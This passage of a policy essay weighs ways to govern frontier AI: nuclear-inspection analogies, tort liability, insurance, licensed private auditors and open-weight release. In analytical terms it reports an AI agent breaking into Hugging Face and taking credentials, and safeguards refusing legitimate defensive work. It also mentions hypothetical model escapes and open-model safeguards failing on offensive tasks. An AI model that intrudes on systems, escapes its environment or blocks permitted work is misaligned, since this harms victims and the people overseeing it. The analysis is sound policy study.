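The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, succeeded where Baruch had failed because it asked for less. It offered countries help with civilian nuclear power and inspected the results, but owned no mines or bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made inspection compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Access to chips could be a reward for joining an AI agreement, as help with nuclear power was for accepting inspection.

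The agency's failures matter as much for AI. Its inspectors once concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then asked countries for wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but each country could refuse. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but the agency could only report this to the UN Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

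An AI agency would have less time to react than nuclear inspectors have had. North Korea took more than three years to test a weapon after it expelled the inspectors. A country that left an AI agreement would already have its data centres and could train a new model within months. The nuclear treaty also took 24 years to enter into force after Baruch's speech.

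## The reply that markets, liability and private standards can manage the risk

Many defenders of private control agree that frontier AI could do great harm, but they doubt that a ministry or licensing agency would prevent more of it than customers, courts, insurers and private inspectors could. Ball thinks laissez-faire would probably fail too, and proposes that private groups such as METR and Apollo Research inspect developers, much as auditors inspect company accounts.

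### Knowledge that no office can collect

In the 1940s the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner cannot run an economy well, because nobody can gather what millions of people know about their own circumstances before it goes out of date. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute applies this argument to AI, calling markets "a discovery process" in which firms try rival ideas and constant turnover shows which ones work. If the government co-owned AI companies, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. Thierer would deal with harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

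Customers help manage the risk because a business that buys access to a model notices when it leaks data or breaks software. The business can often switch to a rival within days, long before a regulator opens an investigation. Outsiders also find problems that official testers miss, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5's filters.

Government regulation also raises practical worries. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on chips, which lacked money and worked with outdated computers even though its mission had support from both parties. AI companies also hesitate to share safety findings with each other because antitrust authorities might treat this as collusion, and they may not trust a regulator who could use the findings against them. An industry body, the Frontier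 Model Forum, already acts as a go-between.

Hayek's argument is strong against officials who want to pick products or run laboratories, but much weaker against inspectors. It depends on knowledge being scattered among millions of people, whereas a few hundred employees of one company know most of what an unreleased model can do. An official with a right to ask could find out. Prices do not help either, because buyers cannot see the risk of a rare disaster.

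### Making the developer pay

Tort law, which lets victims sue whoever injured them, is the usual remedy for harm that prices leave out. American law generally requires the victim of an AI accident to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. This is difficult because courts have not yet settled what counts as reasonable care in building a frontier model.

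Under strict liability, the victim has to show only that the activity caused the harm. Courts already apply this rule to activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. He would apply the same rule to frontier AI.

Strict liability makes good use of dispersed knowledge because no official has to decide which precautions are worthwhile. A company that must pay for accidents will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) replies to three scholars who thought liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation was in place.

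In the hypothetical release from the argument about externalities, the firm earns $20 billion and runs a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The firm would have to face $4 trillion in damages to cancel its expected profit, since 0.5 per cent of $4 trillion is $20 billion. But a smaller liability would give the firm reason to spend $5 billion on testing that cuts the chance of harm to 0.1 per cent.

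| Most the firm could have to pay | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $6 billion | Releases without testing |
| $1.25 trillion | $6.25 billion | $6.25 billion | Either |
| $4 trillion | $20 billion | $9 billion | Tests, then releases |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $15 billion | Tests, then releases |

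Any liability above $1.25 trillion therefore makes the firm do the testing, which turns a release that would cost society $20 billion into one that gains it $15 billion. Liability of $4 trillion matters only if no good precaution exists and the firm should not release at all. Even then it is slightly too low, because the firm would still go ahead with a release that had a 0.4 per cent chance of disaster, on which society loses $10 billion. But the firm has only $1 trillion to pay with, so it still skips the testing.

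Ball would not make developers liable for what their users do. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI will be just as basic to everything people do. He compares a developer to someone in a world of apes who finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts to sell it. He says the seller should not be held responsible for everything people then do with their minds. He adds that plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company involved instead of the guiltiest, and that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims. But he accepts liability when a model escapes from a developer's test environment and harms outsiders.

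The telephone comparison is imperfect because a telephone company doesn't listen to calls or block criminals from making them, while an AI developer decides which requests its model will answer and can watch for misuse. Ball's argument works better for open-weight models, whose developers lose that control on release. Strict liability for misuse might end open release by any company with much to lose.

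### What insurers will carry

Compulsory insurance could make up for what a firm cannot pay itself. It would work like this:

1. The law sets an amount of cover that a developer must hold before releasing a model. Weil would raise the amount as models become more dangerous, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).
2. An insurer examines the developer and sets a premium based on the risk.
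3. A developer that tests more, or guards its weights better, pays less.
4. A developer that cannot find an insurer cannot release the model.

The last step gives insurers much the same power as a licensing authority, except that insurers lose their own money if they are too lenient. According to research cited in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), cybersecurity insurers already act as unofficial regulators by turning disputed risks into conditions for cover.

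Insurers must be able to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it could get. The loss should also happen by chance, not because an insured customer stops being careful. These conditions hold when a chatbot gives a shopper the wrong price, but not when an AI helps to start a pandemic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats a loss of about $20 billion as one that insurers could feasibly cover, at least mostly, and existential risks as commercially uninsurable. In the invented example, the firm would buy the testing only if it had $250 billion of cover on top of its own $1 trillion. Deterring the release outright would take $3 trillion of cover. The world's reinsurers, which insure the insurers, had well under $1 trillion of capital combined in 2025.

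In 2025 and 2026 insurers were cautious about far smaller losses. Older business policies often neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers may owe money for accidents they never priced. By November 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Other insurers chose to cover AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began to offer policies for losses from AI tools that perform badly. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is less than a ten-thousandth of $4 trillion, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the $300 million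 figure too high.

Insurance can make developers more careful about frequent harms that money can repair. For the rarest and worst harms, private insurers would refuse coverage or cap their payments at a small fraction of the loss.

### Near misses and a public backstop

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the same problem, that most of the expected harm lies in disasters for which nobody could pay. He proposes making developers pay earlier, when an AI causes a smaller harm that points to the larger danger. If a model escaped from a test environment and stole money, the court would first award the victims their losses. It would then add punitive damages, based on the catastrophic risk the developer had taken, if the most cost-effective precautions against the theft would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

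In the invented example, the firm ignores $9 trillion of the possible harm, which at a 0.5 per cent chance amounts to $45 billion. If the release also has a 5 per cent chance of a near miss that does $1 billion of damage, the court would have to add $900 billion in punitive damages after a near miss to make the firm account for the missing $45 billion. That is 900 times the actual loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The firm could pay $900 billion only because the near miss is ten times as likely as the disaster. If it were five times as likely, the damages would have to be $1.8 trillion, which would again bankrupt the firm.

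Weil himself warns that companies might prevent near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer might train its model never to steal but do nothing about its tendency to escape. He would therefore allow punitive damages only where the same precautions reduce both risks, but a jury would find it hard to decide when they do.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) criticises the plan partly for this reason and partly because punitive damages would give developers a very noisy signal about what to fix. It proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers for the risk in advance. Officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. This scheme has a clear advantage over lawsuits, because developers would pay even for the risk of a disaster that left no court to sue in.

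In the example, this works well if the estimates are accurate. The fee would be $50 billion without testing and $10 billion with it, so the firm would test, release the model and keep $5 billion. But if officials wrongly put the untested model's chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent, the firm would pay $10 billion and release it untested. If they put the tested model's chance at 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, the fee would rise to $20 billion and the firm would cancel a release that was worth making. Nobody has a track record of telling such small chances apart. Unlike a ban, a fee leaves the firm free to find its own precautions, but somebody in government still has to judge a rare danger in advance, which is the kind of central judgment that Thierer distrusts.

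American nuclear power has combined private insurance with a legal limit on liability since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides how to handle the remaining costs. The scheme gives every operator a reason to worry about the worst-run plant. But the Japanese government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at roughly ten times the American limit.

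*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes adapting this system to AI. Victims of a catastrophe could sue only the developer, not the cloud provider or the business that used the model. This would reduce litigation and let insurers commit all their capacity to covering one company. But the cap on liability would leave the incentive problem unchanged unless the government also charged for the risk above the cap.

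### Private regulators that compete for customers

Since money cannot undo a catastrophe, some defenders of markets want private bodies to check developers before anything goes wrong. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, set out the best-known plan. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Jack Clark a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that legislators cannot write technical rules fast enough for AI, while industry standards bodies leave choices about fairness and acceptable risk to people nobody elected. They would split the work:

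1. The government chooses the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this result.
3. Every company in the industry has to hire one of them, and may switch.
4. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, which gives them a reason to invent better ways of testing.
5. Officials audit the results, and a regulator that falls short can lose its licence.

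The government would license companies to attack frontier models and find out whether the models could help terrorists with biological weapons. A group of experts would decide which testers were good enough, and every frontier developer would have to hire an approved one. The same testers could work in many countries, so one set of tests might satisfy several governments without a treaty.

This could work well for self-driving cars, because accidents happen often enough for officials to compare the safety records of different regulators' customers. It would be harder to apply to catastrophes. A lax regulator that approved ten releases, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, would have a 95 per cent chance of a clean record. A strict regulator whose ten releases each had a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster would have a 99 per cent chance. Officials would have to judge the regulators by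 their methods, so the expert group in the biological weapons example would be doing much of what a licensing authority does.

Hadfield and Clark list other ways the plan could fail. A market with only two or three companies may be too small to support competing regulators, and the frontier AI market is nearly that small. They also note that credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight, failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the American aviation authority had relied on Boeing to certify much of its own work and had too little money to check it. The plan needs a government willing to revoke licences and pay for audits. Regulators paid by the companies they inspect may also come to share those companies' views, as public agencies can.

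Ball borrows the plan but makes it voluntary. A developer that meets a private certifier's standards gets protection from lawsuits over misuse by its customers, unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage certifiers from competing by being lenient, Ball proposes that if the government revokes a certifier's licence, every company it certified loses protection at once. This gives a careful developer a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But if one certifier served most of the industry, officials might not dare to revoke its licence. The protection would also remove part of the little liability that the firm in the example faces, so its care would depend much more on the certifier. Ball allows that protection could end above a threshold, such as $500 million of damage. That version seems much better, because it would limit small lawsuits and keep the threat of large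 ones.

California considered a similar bargain. The first version of its bill SB 813 offered developers immunity from civil lawsuits if a private body chosen by the attorney general had certified their AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 instead lets auditors apply for official status as independent verification organisations, but doesn't require any company to hire one. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

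From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. It bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or companies they have a financial interest in. Its sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. For now, though, a developer can decline an audit. Newsom seems to have found this too weak, because nine days later he asked experts whether auditors should work inside frontier laboratories and whether the state should verify a "kill switch" for frontier models.

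Private regulation may suit DNA suppliers better than AI developers. Epidemics are rare, but there are many suppliers and many orders, so a regulator could send disguised orders for dangerous sequences and count how many each supplier filled. Officials could then compare regulators by those counts. They would still have to require every supplier to join, or those that stayed out could undercut the rest.

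### Selling shares to the whole world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the racing model, addresses the complaint that a few owners decide for everyone. He would leave development to companies but open their ownership to people and governments everywhere. The host government could still make safety rules and block products, but it would promise not to seize the company. There could be one such company or several.

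In one version, anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with ten or even a thousand votes would go only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI, or to founders and other key parties. A single country might own up to 20 per cent. Bostrom hopes that rivals such as China would race less hard if they shared in the profits and had some say.

He compares this with an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. The Gini index runs from 0, where everyone has an equal share, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts such a project at 0.96 even if all Americans had equal influence, while world share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. This is a fair point against nationalisation on grounds of global democracy, but the margin is small, and influence in his model still depends on wealth. The model also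 leaves safety rules mainly to the host government, so foreigners would have no more say over an American licence than they have now.

Wide ownership could reduce the externality. If everyone on Earth held an equal share, the people who bore the harm would also own the company and have reason to vote for caution. In practice, shareholders hold very unequal amounts, and many leave their votes to fund managers. Bostrom considers it an advantage that influential investors would defend the company against confiscation, but they might also fight a safety rule that cost them money, which is what Sachs feared from Anthropic's stock offering.

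Bostrom describes his model as "basically the status quo", though the present arrangement only partly matches it, and he says he is not proposing it out of strong conviction. His most unusual idea is that data centres could run only while enough countries kept sending them a coded signal, so that, for instance, two-thirds of the countries could shut them down. He means this to protect investors from an American seizure. It would also let foreign governments stop a dangerous project, which they could not do with a minority of the shares.

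## The reply that open release and competition are safer

Licences, insurance and certified auditors all depend on a developer that keeps control of its model. Advocates of open weights instead want capable models to be so widely held that no company or government can decide for everyone. Their campaign grew in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model near the American frontier whose weights it planned to publish. American firms feared that Washington would respond by restricting open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Meta but not Anthropic, had signed the protest letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

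Advocates tend to make four claims at once:

- Open weights stop a few companies from monopolising AI.
- They let outsiders find faults that the developer has missed or hidden.
- They give defenders the same tools as attackers.
- Nobody can stop the spread anyway, so restrictions burden only people who obey the law.

Open weights could prevent monopoly and also make attacks more likely, and anyone who believes both has to weigh one danger against the other. If nobody can stop their spread, that is a reason to prepare for it, but it does not make the spread safe.

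### Monopoly and the companies that publish

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case against a licensed industry in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed economists' account of Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban on alcohol and bootleggers got rich from it. In AI, he argued, the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that only large companies can satisfy. He wanted no legal barriers to open models. Most misuse is already a crime, he wrote, and governments should work with companies on better defences. He thought a state would have to become totalitarian to stop AI spreading, because it consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn.

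Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that such rules would hurt, and it signed the 2026 letter. Suleyman, who warns against "naive open source", admitted a conflict of interest in the other direction. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

Open weights loosen a monopoly over the use of AI. A business can run a published model on its own machines, keep its data in-house and change supplier without losing what it has built. Open weights do much less to change who builds frontier models, because training one is still very expensive and the companies that pay for it decide whether to publish the weights.

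Meta is the clearest example. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside a new version of the company's Llama model. He predicted that AI would develop like computer operating systems, where the open system Linux overtook closed rivals. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology, and it did not make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them cost it little. On safety, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can check small bad actors because they have more computing power. He also doubted that closing American models would keep them from China, since spies could steal files that fit on a thumb drive.

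A year later Zuckerberg was writing about superintelligence, and Nolan (2025) reported that he had become cautious about which models to publish. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta hoped to publish later versions, and the company still signed the July letter.

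In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk suggests that companies whose models are slightly behind the best give them away to win users, because nobody pays a premium for them. If he is right, companies will tend to close their models as they catch up. There would then be many open models a little behind the frontier and few at it, which is roughly what has happened.

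### Finding faults and fixing them

Researchers can learn things from a model's weights that they cannot learn by sending questions to a company's server. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. Some research into how a model works internally requires the weights, and outsiders who have them can repeat a developer's tests and compare the results with its claims. Both sides of the argument have some reason to take the document seriously, because its co-author Z.ai is one of China's main publishers of open models.

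Fixing a fault in an open model is harder than finding it. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's filters for every customer at once. Z.ai can publish a corrected model, but each user has to choose to install it, and a criminal would keep the old one. A flaw in a popular open model also passes into the products that people build on it. A widely copied open model can therefore be a single point of failure too, which weakens the letter's complaint that closed models create them. Users can also damage a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for an innocent purpose.

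The comparison with open-source software therefore holds only in part. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can read the faulty line and correct it, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way. Most developers who publish weights also keep their training data and methods private. Outsiders can sometimes scrutinize a model without its weights, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5.

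### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, does not think openness is enough. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up protective technologies more than destructive ones and choosing protections that do not hand power to a central authority. He criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who ignore defence. Where attacking is easier than defending, he writes, people constantly risk catastrophe or permanent rule by someone who poses as their protector.

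His main illustration is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught two earlier outbreaks. People's pocket air testers can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it. Within weeks, any modern medical facility will be able to make a vaccine from open instructions. Buildings already filter their air, and about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The disease disappears in two months without a lockdown.

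Critics told Buterin that such defences might take 50 years to build, whereas superintelligence might arrive within six, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. He takes this objection especially seriously and answered it with two policies. One is liability, mainly for users, but also for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. That would give every data centre and laboratory a reason to improve its security.

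His other policy is a pause button for industrial AI chips, which would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one without military ties, each signed a new authorisation every week. The signatures would cover all the chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army. He wants the world to be able to cut its computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Any one of the three bodies could halt frontier AI everywhere, which is more central power than any national licensing authority would have. Buterin would reserve the pause for emergencies, and he calls both policies stopgaps because he expects that in five years a laptop will do what takes a supercomputer today.

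### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that superintelligence is coming so soon. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that institutions will have time to adapt. One of their arguments against restricting models is that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether it is for marketing or for phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. A developer therefore can't stop the model from helping criminals without also making it less useful to honest users. They argue that spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff are better defences because they work no matter who wrote the email.

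They call the opposite approach nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful AI, export controls on chips and bans on open weights. They think it would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would leave society brittle, because one leak of model weights would defeat a defence that relies on keeping a capability secret.

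*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restriction can gain a few months at most. To gain more, a government would have to control which models companies sell access to, and perhaps which research people publish. The paper recalls that the United States once treated encryption software as an arms export and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking.

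The phishing example supports their side well because an email is harmless until someone misuses it. It fits less well where the information itself is scarce, as rare laboratory expertise might be. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about bioweapons is already online and that the real barriers are materials and equipment. Trials that measure how much AI helps people with such work help test this claim directly.

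Most of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They concede that promoting open models is an exception, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that stops encouraging publication cannot withdraw the weights that companies have already published.

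The resilience policy that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer needs a competent government as much as licensing does. They admit that the American government has done little to protect schools, hospitals and power grids, and they blame slow procedures and too many vetoes. Those obstacles make issuing an order against a few AI companies look easier than improving security in thousands of places. Delaying release and building resilience can also work together, and they accept that government testing before release might give defenders time to prepare.

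### Compared with what?

To judge a particular release, many on both sides use a test called marginal risk. It asks how much an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Kapoor co-wrote, proposed the test, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

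1. Specify the threat: who would attack whom, and how.
2. Measure the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of how much the release would add to the risk.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

By this test, a frightening answer from an open model is little evidence of added risk if a search engine gives the same answer. In 2024 the paper found the evidence of added risk weak for several kinds of misuse, though it predicted that this would change as models and defences improved.

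However, the choice of baseline matters a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 per cent chance of carrying out some attack with existing tools, and that each new open model raises the chance by a further fifth. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the chance is 6.2 per cent. A regulator would notice this only if it also compared each model with the tools available at a fixed starting date.

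The right baseline also depends on who is deciding. A company considering whether to publish a model can fairly include the models that rivals will publish anyway, but a legislature writing a rule for all companies can't, because the rule would change what they publish. If the legislature accepts the companies' baseline, each developer can justify itself by pointing to the others, much as Suleyman did when he defended Inflection's training runs. An American legislature still has to count Chinese models, which its rule might not reach.

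### What publication gives up

Once developers publish a model's weights, they cannot take the model back, see what people do with it, or keep others from removing its safeguards. Z.ai acknowledges these problems in the framework it wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open developer should set stricter limits before release than a closed one, because it cannot undo the release. They add that running and adapting the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so for now the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

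Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, argues for banning open weights at the frontier while leaving smaller models alone. In his conversation with Mounk, he describes a recent attack in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude, and to a lesser extent ChatGPT, to steal Mexican electoral records. The companies shut the hackers out once they discovered the attack, which nobody could have done if the model had been running on the hackers' own machines. But by Mallaby's account, the hackers had already taken nearly everyone's records, so control of the servers limited the damage but did not prevent it.

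In a statement from Anthropic (2026), Dario Amodei rejects a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would not stop criminals or hostile governments. But he disputes the July letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the reverse is true in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even with heavy government spending. He would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, including the closed models his own company sells.

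The balance between attack and defence therefore differs by field. A software company can use AI to find a flaw and send every customer a fix within days, but nobody can update human immune systems that way. Buterin's proposal to filter air is the best answer to Amodei, because a filter catches any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. However, it works only in buildings that have filters, and attackers would not wait for the rest to install them.

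### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the security team first turned to a leading American model, but its safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, and expelled the intruder.

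OpenAI later disclosed that the intruder was its own agent. The agent ran on two closed American models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. The company it attacked defended itself with an open Chinese model that CAISI (2026), the American federal testing centre, ranked behind the US frontier. This is the best single piece of evidence that defenders need capable tools they control.

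This is still only one case, and a programme like the one that gave chosen cyber-defenders access to Mythos 5 could have met the same need if Hugging Face had joined it beforehand. Any criminal could also have downloaded GLM-5.2. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for access, and may not want to send stolen passwords to someone else's server.

### How far behind the open models are

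The claim that nobody can stop the spread depends partly on the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI and CAISI have both measured this gap and got different results.

| What was compared | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, 2025 estimate | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
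| Cyber capability, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

Open models seem to trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability, so a rule against open frontier models might give more time where it matters most. The estimates mostly compare models that people can already use, and open models are further behind the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the open-weight model was well below the best closed models. It completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The British and American institutes still judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once someone gave it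 access to the network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive tasks.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese open models because they were cheap, good and easy to adapt. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also warns that penalising open models at home would let other countries take the lead in them.

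This is strong evidence that one country acting alone cannot end the use of open models. It may still be possible to influence the most capable ones, because only a few companies train open models near the frontier, and they depend on scarce chips. After eight days of talks with researchers and companies in China, Mallaby thought an agreement with Beijing was worth trying.

### Testing the worst case, and leaving things out

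Before publishing a model, a developer can test how dangerous it could become in hostile hands. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in six years, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes how they acted as a well-funded attacker and made the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its high-risk threshold. In biology it was perhaps slightly ahead of existing open models.

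This is a much better test than checking whether the published model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker will remove the refusals. But it only covers the attack methods available when it is run. The weights stay public while those methods improve, so the developer has to leave a margin for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on hazardous biology out of the training data and compared the results with ordinary models. The filtered models did as well on unrelated tasks, and they resisted tampering more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. They were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and a much larger model might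 work out some of the missing knowledge from general science. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as another promising way to make open weights safer.

If such methods work at the frontier, much of the dispute over open weights will disappear, at least for biology. Hacking skills are harder to filter out, because a model that writes good software has learned most of what it needs to find security flaws.

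### Open data and open models in biology

Biologists were sharing DNA sequences and protein structures in public databases long before AI developers released open weights, and the benefits have been major. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without a sample of the virus. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on structures that laboratories had been sharing since the 1970s.

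Biologists can also reproduce a closed tool quickly. DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without publishing the code, and scientists protested. By the end of the year, other teams had released comparable models, and DeepMind had made its code available for academic use.

Biological design models are small, however, so the cost of computing does little to prevent misuse. Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fifth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Thousands of laboratories could run it.

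Evo 2's developers published its weights, code and training data, but they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. As they intended, the model performs badly on those viruses. The viable virus genomes that researchers have made with it infect only bacteria. The company EvolutionaryScale similarly left out data on viruses and toxins when it trained the open version of its protein model ESM3, released in 2024.

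These exclusions could hold back useful research, because a model trained on human viruses could help predict which strain will evade a vaccine. They also give only partial protection, as independent researchers have since found with Evo 2. Some biosecurity specialists would therefore restrict only a narrow class of new data, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence at the point where someone tries to buy the DNA, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone, but this works only if suppliers check their orders.

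### When competition helps

Competition makes products safer when customers can see the harm and know whom to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and if it was, the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still argue about whether social media harms its users, so a platform gains little by being careful. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to copy its recommendations. Even with cars, people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety in the industry's early decades.

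If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can complain and move to a rival, as with a faulty car, and open models make moving easier. Competition does nothing to prevent an epidemic that a model helped start, because the victims were never customers and investigators may never identify the model. It can even make such an epidemic more likely. In the race model, a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and a rival that publishes its weights lets more teams stay close behind.

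Competition can also weaken safeguards directly. After the break-in at Hugging Face, David Sacks, until recently President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". He had a point about the defenders, but as a general rule this would let the least careful capable developer set the standard for everyone. In late July 2026, 1,324 employees of competing frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

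Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models would leave most of this competition alone. Start-ups and universities could keep publishing as they do now, as could larger firms whose models fell below the capability threshold. A developer whose model was above it could first sell access for a few months while outsiders tested the model and defenders fixed the weaknesses it could exploit, then publish the weights if the tests went well. Andreessen would still object that large companies will lobby over where the threshold is set, and the one in Anthropic's own draft bill suggests he would be right.

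## How AI companies have behaved under their own rules

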